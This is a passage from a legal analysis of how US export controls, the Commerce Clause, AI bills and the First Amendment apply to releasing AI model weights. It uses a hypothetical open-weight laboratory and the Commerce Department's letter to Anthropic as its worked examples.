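Rozenshtein considers the legal basis for the Anthropic letter at least plausible, and he calls model weights "the cleanest fit" for export control law. A download of the weights by someone abroad is an export in the ordinary sense of the word.

The objection about countries is also much weaker. BIS could write to the California laboratory and require a licence only for exports to Russian and Chinese military intelligence. The laboratory cannot post a file publicly and keep it from those agencies, so this narrow letter would obstruct an open release about as much as a worldwide one. BIS would also find it easier to show a risk of diversion, since an open release lets anyone download the file.

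A letter to an open-weight developer could therefore rest on section 744.22(b) alone and have a firmer legal basis than the one Anthropic received. But the section applies only to items subject to the EAR, which do not include published weights.

### A letter the day before the upload

Suppose the California laboratory plans to post its weights on a Tuesday and the letter arrives on Monday. Unpublished weights are generally subject to the EAR, so the letter takes effect at once. If it applies worldwide, the laboratory needs a licence to send the weights to a colleague in Brussels. If the weights count as technology, it also needs a licence to let its Indian engineer open the file.

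It is less clear that the letter forbids Tuesday's upload. As with any release from an American server, the upload is not an export, and the later downloads are of published material. Read literally, the rules let the laboratory avoid the letter's licence requirement by publishing the weights, which the letter was meant to prevent.

A court might well resist that result, because it would let any company avoid a letter's licence requirement by publishing whatever BIS was worried about. The government could argue that the upload and the downloads are one transmission, and point out that ECRA punishes people who attempt a violation or cause someone else to commit one.

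The laboratory could argue that if the downloads are lawful, there is no violation to attempt or cause. This is the stronger reading of the text. But its managers would risk prison if a judge disagreed, so in practice a letter would probably stop the release.

The laboratory would have another defence if its weights qualify as the result of fundamental research, because section 744.22(b) would then not apply to them even on Monday. It would lose that exclusion by accepting a national security restriction, but not merely by receiving a letter.

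BIS also has to learn about the release in time. The voluntary arrangement under the June executive order allows for a government review of up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer point out that the order expressly does not create mandatory licensing. But the order also leaves Commerce's powers under ECRA in place, so a laboratory that volunteers for review may give BIS the warning it needs to send a letter.

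### A letter the day after

If the letter arrives a day after the weights are published, they are no longer subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so section 744.22(b) does not apply to them. The parallel provision on military uses, section 744.21(b), refers to "any item" without adding "subject to the EAR". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) might try to rely on that omission, but it would probably fail because published material is excluded from the regulations as a whole.

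BIS would do better to amend the exclusion. It could do so quickly because of the APA exemption, although ECRA requires advance notice to two congressional committees. An amendment could stop the laboratory and American repositories from distributing the file, but it could do little about copies already abroad.

A letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that arrives after a laboratory has published a model's weights could still restrict what the laboratory has not published, such as a stronger version in training. It would not bind other people who hold the public weights, because it imposes a licence requirement only on the person BIS informs.

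The Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic three days after the company released its models. The letter was still in time because Anthropic could turn the models off. The same delay would have been too late for an open-weight release, because a developer cannot turn off copies that others have downloaded.

### Challenging a letter in court

People harmed by a federal agency's decision usually sue under the APA, which allows a court to set aside a decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. ECRA also exempts BIS from the APA's judicial review sections. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, examined the same exemption in an earlier export statute and concluded that it made licensing decisions "final and unreviewable". A court would probably not hear an argument from the California laboratory that the letter is pointless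 because an equally good Chinese model is free to download, even if that is true.

The exemption does not bar constitutional claims, and it probably also allows some claims that an official acted without legal authority. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard such a claim under the earlier export statute and ruled against the official, even though the statute declared the official's order final and closed to judicial review.

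These claims rarely succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared them to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. To win, a challenger must show that the agency acted entirely outside its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute, not just that it misread the law.

The objections to the Anthropic letter vary in strength under that test. Skipping the comment period in section 4817 would breach an express requirement of the statute, but the government could rely on section 744.22 instead. Applying section 744.22 to the whole world would mainly breach BIS's own regulation, so that objection fits the test less well. Section 4817(b)(4) does contain a specific prohibition, which bars controls under that subsection on anything that IEEPA's exemption for informational materials protects.

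A challenger could also invoke the major questions doctrine. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to claim a power of vast economic and political significance. Control over who may use a model that hundreds of millions of people rely on might be such a power, and ECRA does not mention remote access.

The major questions doctrine is less promising for an open-weight developer because Congress passed ECRA so that the government could restrict exports of sensitive technology for national security reasons, and a letter about one laboratory's file is a fairly small use of that power. The justices also disagree about how far the doctrine extends. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), which held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The argument would be stronger if BIS used letters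 to build a licensing system for all large open models.

Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon arose under other laws, but it gives some idea of how judges treat security claims about AI companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*, however, reports that a divided appeals panel in Washington found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain. In a challenge to an export letter, the APA exemption might keep a court from examining the government's evidence at all.

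The only known lawsuit over the Anthropic letter ended without a ruling. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, who had lost access to Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding its authority under ECRA and IEEPA. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. That is correct, but a letter under section 744.22 does not need a classification beyond EAR99.

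Legion asked the court to set the letter aside. Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of joining the case. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July, a week after the government lifted the controls, that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims.

Other challenges could end the same way, because the government can withdraw a letter before a judge rules on it and then argue that nothing remains to decide. Courts sometimes hear such cases anyway if the dispute is likely to recur and each instance ends too quickly to litigate. An open-weight laboratory that refused to negotiate would have a better chance of getting a ruling than Legion did, but it would probably have to hold back its weights during the case.

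## Free sharing and the power to regulate commerce

Congress can almost certainly regulate the California laboratory's release even though the laboratory earns nothing from it. The file crosses state and national borders, and the Supreme Court has held for more than a century that moving something across a border can be commerce even if nothing is sold. Weights that people share by hand within one state are a harder case. Congress could probably regulate that sharing too, as part of a broader law on AI models, but it has not passed such a law.

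The issue arises because Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it. The Commerce Clause lets it regulate commerce "with foreign Nations, and among the several States", and most federal regulation of business rests on that clause. Export controls can also draw on Congress's powers over defence and foreign affairs, so a challenger who won on the Commerce Clause might still lose the case. Mark and Scher examine the constitutional challenges that a licensing system for AI models might face, but do not include a challenge based on the commerce power. Its absence is a modest sign that lawyers do not expect such a challenge to be the main obstacle.

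### The three categories

In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court sorted what Congress may regulate under the clause into three categories:

- the channels of interstate commerce, such as roads, shipping routes and communications networks;
- the instrumentalities of interstate commerce, such as trains and aircraft, and the people and things that move in it;
- activities that substantially affect interstate commerce.

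None of these categories requires payment. Most disputes about non-commercial activity concern substantial effects, the category that lets Congress regulate conduct inside a single state.

### Home-grown wheat and free marijuana

Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had a federal allotment of 11.1 acres for his 1941 wheat crop and planted 23. The government charged him a penalty of 49 cents on each of 239 extra bushels, or $117.11. Filburn objected that Congress could not regulate wheat he grew for his own farm. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), Justice Robert Jackson acknowledged that the law extended to production "not intended in any part for commerce", but the Court upheld it, reasoning that a farmer who grows his own wheat does not buy any, and if many farmers do the same, the national price falls.

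In *Lopez*, the Supreme Court limited Congress's power to regulate commerce by striking down a federal ban on guns near schools. Alfonso Lopez, a student prosecuted under the ban, had taken a handgun to school and, according to the appeals court, expected $40 for delivering it to someone. But the ban itself had nothing to do with economic activity, and prosecutors did not have to connect the gun to interstate commerce. For much the same reasons, the Court in *United States v. Morrison* (2000) struck down a law that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers.

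The closest case to a free release is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Angel Raich used marijuana for a serious illness, as California law allowed, and two caregivers gave her locally grown marijuana for free. Diane Monson grew her own until federal agents destroyed her six plants. The women argued that Congress had no power over marijuana that nobody sold and that never left the state, but the Court ruled against them, six to three.

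Neither woman disputed that Congress could regulate the national drug market as a whole. The majority reasoned that officials cannot easily tell local marijuana from marijuana grown elsewhere, and that high demand would draw some of it into the illegal market. Congress therefore had a "rational basis" for believing that an exemption would leave a large gap in the law. The Court did not require proof that the gap would appear, and it refused to exempt individual cases from a valid regulatory scheme.

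The majority still had to explain why growing a plant for personal use is economic when carrying a gun near a school is not. It relied on a 1966 edition of Webster's dictionary, which defines economics as "the production, distribution, and consumption of commodities". The definition doesn't mention price or profit, so distributing something as a gift can be economic activity. This explains why the gun law was struck down despite Lopez's $40, and why Raich lost even though her caregivers charged her nothing. The Court looked mainly at what the statute regulated and much less at whether the person in the case had made money.

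Sandra Day O'Connor (2005), dissenting in *Gonzales v. Raich*, called the majority's definition "breathtaking". She wrote that most things people buy have a home-made equivalent, such as playing charades instead of going to the cinema. Justice Clarence Thomas warned that Congress could now regulate clothes drives and potluck suppers, both of which involve giving things away. The objection is strong, because it is hard to think of an activity that doesn't produce, distribute or consume something. The majority's best answer is that it was describing commodities with an "established, and lucrative, interstate market", which gives a later court some room to read the ruling more narrowly.

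None of the six justices who voted against Raich still sits on the Court. But the Court relied on the decision again in *Taylor v. United States* (2016), a case about the robbery of drug dealers, and lower courts have to follow *Raich*.

*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) added another limit. The Affordable Care Act required most Americans to have health insurance, and five justices concluded that Congress could not impose that requirement under its commerce power, though the Court upheld it as a tax. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the power "presupposes the existence of commercial activity to be regulated". He objected that the Act forced people who were doing nothing to buy something, so his opinion offers little support to a laboratory that has trained a model and is distributing it, even though it charges nothing. *NFIB* would matter more if Congress ordered companies that own advanced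 chips to train models for the public.

### Crossing a border without profit

The government usually does not need to show a market effect when something crosses a state line. In *Caminetti v. United States* (1917), two men had taken two women from Sacramento to Reno. The Mann Act made it a crime to transport women across state lines for prostitution or "any other immoral purpose", and the men's lawyers argued that it covered only vice for profit. The Court disagreed, and held that Congress could regulate the journey under the commerce power whether or not anyone expected to earn money from it. The Court later relied on a passage from *Caminetti* in *Lopez* when it described Congress's power over the channels of interstate commerce.

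*United States v. Simpson* (1920) concerned a man who bought five quarts of whiskey in Cheyenne, Wyoming, and drove them to Denver in his own car for his own use. A federal law banned bringing liquor into states that prohibited it. The trial court thought a private trip with no sale at the end was not commerce, but the Supreme Court reversed. An engineer who drives from California to Nevada with a model on a laptop is in much the same position as Simpson.

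The power over foreign commerce is, if anything, broader. In *Board of Trustees of the University of Illinois v. United States* (1933), a state university imported scientific apparatus for teaching and objected to paying customs duty. The Court held that it had to pay. The university mainly argued that it was part of a state government, so the Court did not rule directly on profit. Still, the Court treated the import of teaching equipment as foreign commerce and did not suggest that the university's purpose could take it outside Congress's power.

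O'Connor wrote that the Court enforces limits on the commerce power to protect areas that have historically belonged to the states. Those areas include education and most criminal law. Her reason hardly applies to exports, because the Constitution deliberately moved control of foreign trade to Congress. Chief Justice John Marshall treated embargoes as an accepted federal power as early as *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824).

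Justice Thomas made the best counterargument in a separate opinion in *Lopez*. He wrote that when the states ratified the Constitution, "commerce" meant selling, buying and bartering, and transporting things for those purposes. On that view, neither Simpson's drive nor a free download in Berlin would be commerce. No other justice joined the opinion, and adopting his view would mean abandoning a large body of precedent.

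### Non-profits and data

Non-profit status does not exempt a laboratory from the Commerce Clause. *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997) involved a non-profit Christian Science summer camp in Maine that drew about 95% of its campers from other states. Maine denied the camp a property tax exemption that it gave to charities serving mostly state residents. The Court held that the camp was engaged in commerce and that the tax rule unlawfully discriminated against interstate commerce. It saw no reason to exclude non-profits from the clause, either as a source of federal power or as a limit on state law.

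However, the camp charged its campers about $400 a week. The case establishes that a nonprofit can engage in commerce, but leaves open whether giving something away counts as commerce.

*Reno v. Condon* (2000) helps fill that gap. The Court unanimously upheld a federal law restricting what states could do with the personal information that drivers supply to get a licence. Because states had long sold this data to insurers and marketers, the Court considered it an article of commerce and held that Congress could regulate its "sale or release into the interstate stream of business". The word "release" suggests that a particular transfer need not involve payment, as long as the data is something businesses trade.

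### The California release

Suppose Congress required a licence to publish the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A California laboratory that used three times that many to train its model might sue, arguing that giving the weights away for free is not commerce.

The government's simplest answer is that the file moves through a channel of commerce when people in Nevada and Berlin download copies over an interstate network. *Simpson* did not require a buyer, and a download at least involves a second party. The government would not have to show that the model has any commercial value, so the argument would also cover a tiny model for identifying birdsong.

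The weights are probably also a thing in commerce under *Condon*. Hosting companies charge customers to run open-weight models, and the laboratory's Apache licence allows this. The laboratory earns nothing, but it supplies the article that others sell. This argument is weaker for a model that no business uses.

The substantial-effects argument works much as it did in *Wickard*. A company that downloads the laboratory's model may cancel its subscription to a closed one, and if thousands do the same, the price of closed models falls. Copies of a weight file are also more interchangeable than bushels of wheat. The laboratory could argue that a weight file is not a "commodity" because the EAR define that word to exclude software and technology, but that definition only sorts items for licensing, and *Raich* used the word in its ordinary economic sense. *Condon* applied similar reasoning to data.

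The laboratory would do better to rely on a free speech argument. The majority in *Raich* accepted that Congress need not make detailed findings before it regulates commerce, but made an exception for laws that raise a "special concern such as the protection of free speech". A careful Congress would therefore record its reasons for restricting weights, even if the Commerce Clause alone did not require it.

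### Weights shared by hand within one state

Now suppose the laboratory shares the weights only on portable drives. It gives the drives to the members of a club, all of whom live in California and promise to keep the drives in the state. This is physically easy, since even a model with a trillion weights can fit on one portable drive.

Nothing crosses a border or travels over a network, so *Caminetti* and *Simpson* do not help the government. *Condon* helps only a little, because the club is not releasing anything into a stream of business. The government would have to argue mainly from substantial effects, for which *Raich* is a strong precedent. The *Raich* majority expected an exemption for home-grown marijuana to cover sharing with "friends, neighbors, and family members", and thought this could have a substantial effect on the interstate market.

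Weights shared locally are at greater risk of leaking than marijuana grown locally. A grower can produce only so many plants and no longer has the ones given away. A club member can copy the drive and keep the original, and if one member breaks the promise and uploads the file, anyone in the world can download it.

In *United States v. Stewart* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied *Raich* to uphold a man's conviction for possessing machine guns he had built at home. It had earlier thrown out the conviction, but the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Raich*. A court could reason the same way about a model copied at home.

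Congress's power to ban private copies of model weights then depends on the rest of the federal law. In *Raich*, the marijuana ban was part of a comprehensive system that controlled the production, distribution and possession of drugs. If Congress created a licensing system for large AI models, it could plausibly argue that unlicensed local copies would undermine that system. A statute that only made it a crime to possess certain weights at home would look more like the gun law in *Lopez*.

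Exemptions could also weaken the government's case. If the licensing system let anyone publish weights online, as the 2025 export rule did, the government could hardly claim that a few drives in Sacramento would defeat the system. Thomas similarly argued in a 2021 opinion that federal tolerance of state-legal marijuana had undercut the reasoning of *Raich*.

Congress could avoid much of the argument by adding a jurisdictional element, a fact the government must prove in each case to connect it to interstate commerce. After *Lopez*, Congress amended the gun law to cover a firearm that "has moved in or that otherwise affects" interstate or foreign commerce, and appeals courts have upheld the new version. A law on weights could apply to any model trained or copied on equipment that had crossed a state or national border. The government could easily prove that connection, because nearly all advanced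 AI chips are made abroad. Appeals courts have accepted similar wording in laws on child abuse images, though a court might worry that the same test would cover almost anything a person does on a computer.

The current export rules do not restrict the club if all its members are American citizens. Handing a drive to a foreign member could be a deemed export. The promise to keep the drives in California weakens the laboratory's position, because weights shared on those terms are not "published". Even so, sharing EAR99 weights with members from most countries would not require a licence.

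### The student who gave software away

A law can cover less than the Constitution allows. In 1994 federal prosecutors charged David LaMacchia, a 21-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, over an online bulletin board where users exchanged copyrighted software for free. They said software companies had lost more than $1 million, but LaMacchia had made no money.

At that time criminal copyright infringement required a purpose of "commercial advantage or private financial gain". The prosecutors could not show that, so they charged LaMacchia with conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the case. He relied on *Dowling*, the decision about bootleg Elvis Presley records, and concluded that the government could not use a general fraud law to punish copyright infringement that Congress had chosen not to make a crime. He criticized LaMacchia's conduct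 and suggested that Congress could change the law.

Congress used the No Electronic Theft Act of 1997 to extend criminal copyright law to free sharing. The Act widened "financial gain" to include receiving, or expecting to receive, anything of value, including other copyrighted works, which covers people who swap files. It also made it a crime to copy or distribute copyrighted works worth more than $1,000 in total within 180 days, "including by electronic means", even without any gain.

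The Act rests partly on Congress's separate power over copyright, so it does not test the Commerce Clause. It also does not affect the California laboratory, because the laboratory is giving away its own model. But it shows that a profit requirement in a federal statute may be only a drafting choice, which Congress can reverse once free distribution becomes a problem.

Narrow wording about commerce can have the same effect as a profit requirement. In *United States v. Schaefer* (2007), the Tenth Circuit reversed convictions for receiving and possessing child abuse images because prosecutors had proved only that the defendant used the internet. The statute required the images to have moved across state lines, and the court would not assume that they had. Congress amended the law the following year to cover the use of any "means or facility" of interstate commerce. The Supreme Court similarly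 reads "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce", a phrase it treats as a sign that Congress meant to use its full power over commerce.

### How AI laws and bills define a release

Drafters of AI legislation have mostly avoided LaMacchia's loophole. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines "deploy" to mean "release, sell, or otherwise provide access to" a system outside the developer's custody, "including by releasing an open-source" system. The U.S. Congress' earlier *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) has almost the same definition.

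The California laboratory would have to take part in the testing programme before publishing its model's weights, and give the weights to the Energy Department on request. The penalty for not complying is at least $1 million a day, so a month of noncompliance could cost $30 million, regardless of what the model earned. A company in Ohio that substantially modified the model and posted its own version would probably have to take part as well.

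The bill's ban probably would not cover the club in California. The bill bans deployment only "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" and uses federal gun law's definition of that phrase. That definition covers commerce between a place in a state and a place outside it, but excludes commerce between two places in the same state, even if it passes through another state. A download from Los Angeles to San Francisco might therefore fall outside the ban even if it travelled through Nevada. A worldwide release clearly falls within the ban, unless a court decided that a free transfer is not "commerce", which *Simpson* makes unlikely.

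Hawley's other bill, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), is much broader. It would ban exports to China of any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. It uses ECRA's definition of "export," which does not require a sale, and it expressly defines technology to include software. The export ban has no exclusion for published material. Unless Commerce added one in its regulations, the California laboratory could hardly post its weights lawfully, since people in China would download them.

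The bill would also ban imports of Chinese AI technology. TechInformed (2025) reported that this would stop Americans from downloading models such as DeepSeek R1, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and fines of up to $100 million for companies. That reading of the import ban is plausible, but the bill does not define "importation", and a court might hesitate to apply the word to a download. The $100 million fine comes from a separate part of the bill, which covers research that benefits China.

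California has enacted a definition of deployment that covers free release. *California Senate Bill 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines "deploy" as giving a third party access to a frontier model so that it can use, modify or copy the model or combine it with other software. Modification, copying and combination fit downloaded weights better than a hosted model. Giving the model to someone primarily to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so the laboratory could send it to outside testers before release.

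SB 53 treats anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier developer. When the California laboratory posts its weights, it must publish a short transparency report on matters such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Stricter duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

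California does not need the commerce power to pass such a law, because states have general authority to legislate. The Commerce Clause limits that authority, as it did Maine's in *Camps Newfound*. California could not impose stricter rules on models from Texas just because they came from Texas. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers in other states, so a rule that treated developers from every state alike would have a good chance of surviving.

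The difference between state and federal power shows in how legislation is worded. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats California's definition of "deploy" nearly word for word but adds that the developer must make the model available "in interstate or foreign commerce". It also gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, a change in how a model is deployed that requires a new risk assessment. A company therefore could not treat an open release as a minor update to a model it already offered through an API.

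An earlier California bill, *SB 1047*, covered free release by naming public use alongside commercial use. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred making a dangerous model available for "commercial or public, or foreseeably public, use". An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the later SB 53 as much narrower and focused on transparency. A private draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball covers free release more explicitly than SB 1047, listing open-weights release as one "distribution mode" alongside hosted access and models installed on a user's device.

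New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, deploying a model included making it "foreseeably available" to others for use, modification or copying, again with no mention of payment. New York later amended the Act to bring it closer to California's law. Its main duties now apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would probably exclude the California laboratory.

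Revenue thresholds like these are the main way that current texts spare small non-profits, but unlike an exemption for free sharing, they do not depend on whether the developer charges for its model. Under SB 53, a company with $600 million in revenue has the full duties even if it gives its model away, while a small laboratory that charges for its model does not. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years before a developer counts as large. The bill does not define revenue, but if donations do not count, a laboratory that spent $2 billion of donated money on a very powerful open model could fall below the revenue threshold.

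Newer federal proposals would do more than require reports and plans. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any advanced model is released. Such a system would be much closer to the comprehensive scheme in *Raich*, and so would give Congress its best case for regulating copies that never leave a state.

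## Free-speech limits on controlling weights

A law that satisfied the Commerce Clause would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. No court has decided whether model weights are speech. The closest rulings concern encryption programs and files for making guns, and they protect code mainly where people use it to explain ideas. Few people read weight files for that purpose, so an AI laboratory's claim to protection is weaker than a cryptographer's. A licence that officials could refuse for almost any reason would be vulnerable in court, but a simple duty to notify the government would probably survive.

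### How courts test limits on speech

A court first asks whether the First Amendment covers the activity. If it does, the government can still regulate it but must justify the law. A law that targets a subject, such as a ban on pamphlets about abortion, is content-based and gets strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. A content-neutral law, such as a noise limit for all loudspeakers, gets intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass.

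Courts apply the intermediate scrutiny test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968) to conduct that is partly expressive. David O'Brien burned his draft card outside a Boston courthouse to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government had an important interest in a working draft system, that interest was unrelated to suppressing his opinion, and the law restricted expression no more than necessary.

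A prior restraint stops speech before anyone hears it, usually through a censor's licence or a court order. Courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Courts may treat dangerous technical detail differently. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the order.

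### Encryption code

In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that prints the source code of several encryption programs. The department told him the book was outside its rules but he needed a licence for a diskette containing the same code. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled against him. The judge assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the diskette. Applying the *O'Brien* test, he concluded that the government was regulating the code for what it could do on a computer, not for any idea in it. He left it to the executive branch to decide whether the control was worthwhile when anyone could type in the code from the book. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 without ruling on the speech claim.

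Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he developed an encryption method called Snuffle, which he described in an academic paper, two C programs, and plain English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three. When control of civilian encryption moved to the Commerce Department, he challenged the EAR too.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). The majority relied on cryptographers' statements that they use source code to set out a method precisely and let colleagues test it, much as mathematicians use equations. The government objected that source code can also control a computer. The majority answered that a computer cannot run source code until someone compiles it, and that expression does not lose its protection because it has some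 function. It added that computers would soon obey spoken commands, much as AI models now do, and that this should not let the government license speech.

The holding was narrow. The majority wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and in a footnote it took no position on object code because the record contained nothing about its expressive uses. The remedy, however, covered more than source code. The government asked the judges to limit it to source code, but they refused because that would have required rewriting the regulation's definitions of "software" and "items".

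On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor and agreed to rehear the case before more judges, in an order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999). The government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. The withdrawn opinion binds no court, including those in California, although judges and lawyers still cite it.

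Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but required a licence for an electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. They did not ask how Junger's readers would use his code. They considered its ability to run a computer relevant only at the next stage, when a court applies intermediate scrutiny. They sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed that test. *Junger* remains good law in the four states of the Sixth Circuit.

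The Second Circuit also considered object code in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs, in both source and object code. The court treated both forms as speech when one programmer shares them with another, because a skilled person can get information from either. But it held that giving commands to a computer is never protected speech and, applying intermediate scrutiny, upheld the order to take the program down.

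### Files for making guns

In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down its files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that anyone could make with a suitable 3D printer. The company sued and asked for an order letting it publish while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit refused by two votes to one in *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016), without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that files posted during the case would never go away, so a temporary order in the company's favour would in effect be permanent. Judge Edith Jones dissented and would have treated the State Department's rule as a content-based prior restraint. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (Certpool, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*). A laboratory that asked a court for permission to post its weights before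 trial would meet the same objection, because the judge could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish its gun files. A group of states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked publication the day before it was due to start. In *Washington v. Department of State*, he ruled in 2019 that the department had failed to notify Congress and to explain its change of position, but he did not decide the speech question either. He had observed earlier in the case that the company could still email or mail the files to people inside the United States, so the rule limited its speech without ending it. When the government moved gun files to Commerce in 2020, another Seattle judge blocked the transfer. The Ninth Circuit lifted that order in 2021 because the export statutes, including ECRA, exempt such rules from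 APA review.

New Jersey then tried to restrict the files itself with a November 2018 law that makes it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state code that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, decided on 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit unanimously held that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but that this cannot be assumed because code is inherently functional. The person claiming protection must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. The amendment does not cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent.

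Five factors guide that inquiry: the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, the purpose of the code, and what it communicates, if anything. Defense Distributed had listed its file formats and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but it had not explained which files the law banned or what ideas they conveyed. The trial judge had invited the company to add those facts, and it declined, so the appeals court upheld the dismissal. The appeals court did not decide what level of scrutiny applied or whether the law was a prior restraint.

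Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the decision improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article, presents the decision as a new obstacle to that protection. Both readings are fair, since the court accepted that code can be protected speech but made that principle harder to rely on.

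Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the Third Circuit now conflicts with *Junger*. Under *Junger*, a court considers what code does only after accepting that the code is speech, but under the Third Circuit's test a court can end the case at the start because of what the code does. The petition also reports that a federal judge in Florida adopted the five-part inquiry two weeks after the Third Circuit's ruling. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November. By 2 December the justices had not announced whether they would hear the case.

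### Files that nobody can read

None of these courts ruled on a file that no human can read. *Bernstein* and *Junger* concerned source code. *Corley* also covered object code, but only because some programmers can understand it. The Third Circuit noted that some gun design files are neither source nor object code, and left their status to be decided in a case with better evidence. Weights are harder to read than any of these files, even for a trained engineer.

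On the Third Circuit's five matters, the laboratory's case would be weak at first, because people obtain the file mainly to load it into a program that then does something. But the laboratory could strengthen its case with evidence of the kind Bernstein supplied. Researchers publish weights so that others can check the results in a paper. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, analyse the numbers themselves to find out how a model represents concepts. The *Bernstein* majority counted colleagues' ability to compile source code and test the working program in the code's favour, and weights serve that purpose rather well.

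The best reply to this argument is in the law professor Orin Kerr's criticism of *Junger*. Handing someone a new padlock to take apart is the clearest way to explain it, but that does not make the padlock speech, because any object conveys information about itself. On this view, the fact that researchers learn from a model would protect their papers about it but not the model. The government can regulate who receives I-beams and vaccines even though engineers and biologists learn from them.

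### The debate over weights

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights serve mainly to make machines act, and that people do not use them to express ideas to each other. He accepts two exceptions. First, a restriction might violate the rights of people who want to use a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even if the game's object code is not speech. Second, the First Amendment would apply if someone published weights as a protest against regulation, though the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

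The description of weights as instructions is open to question, because the weights are data and the instructions are in a separate program. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, builds on that difference. He would give algorithms the limited protection that courts give to instructions, such as guides to tax evasion. But he regards a language model's weights as data that encode a huge body of human speech, which people selected and arranged. Training one model on Fox News transcripts and another on MSNBC transcripts, for example, produces two different views of the world. Paradis concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny.

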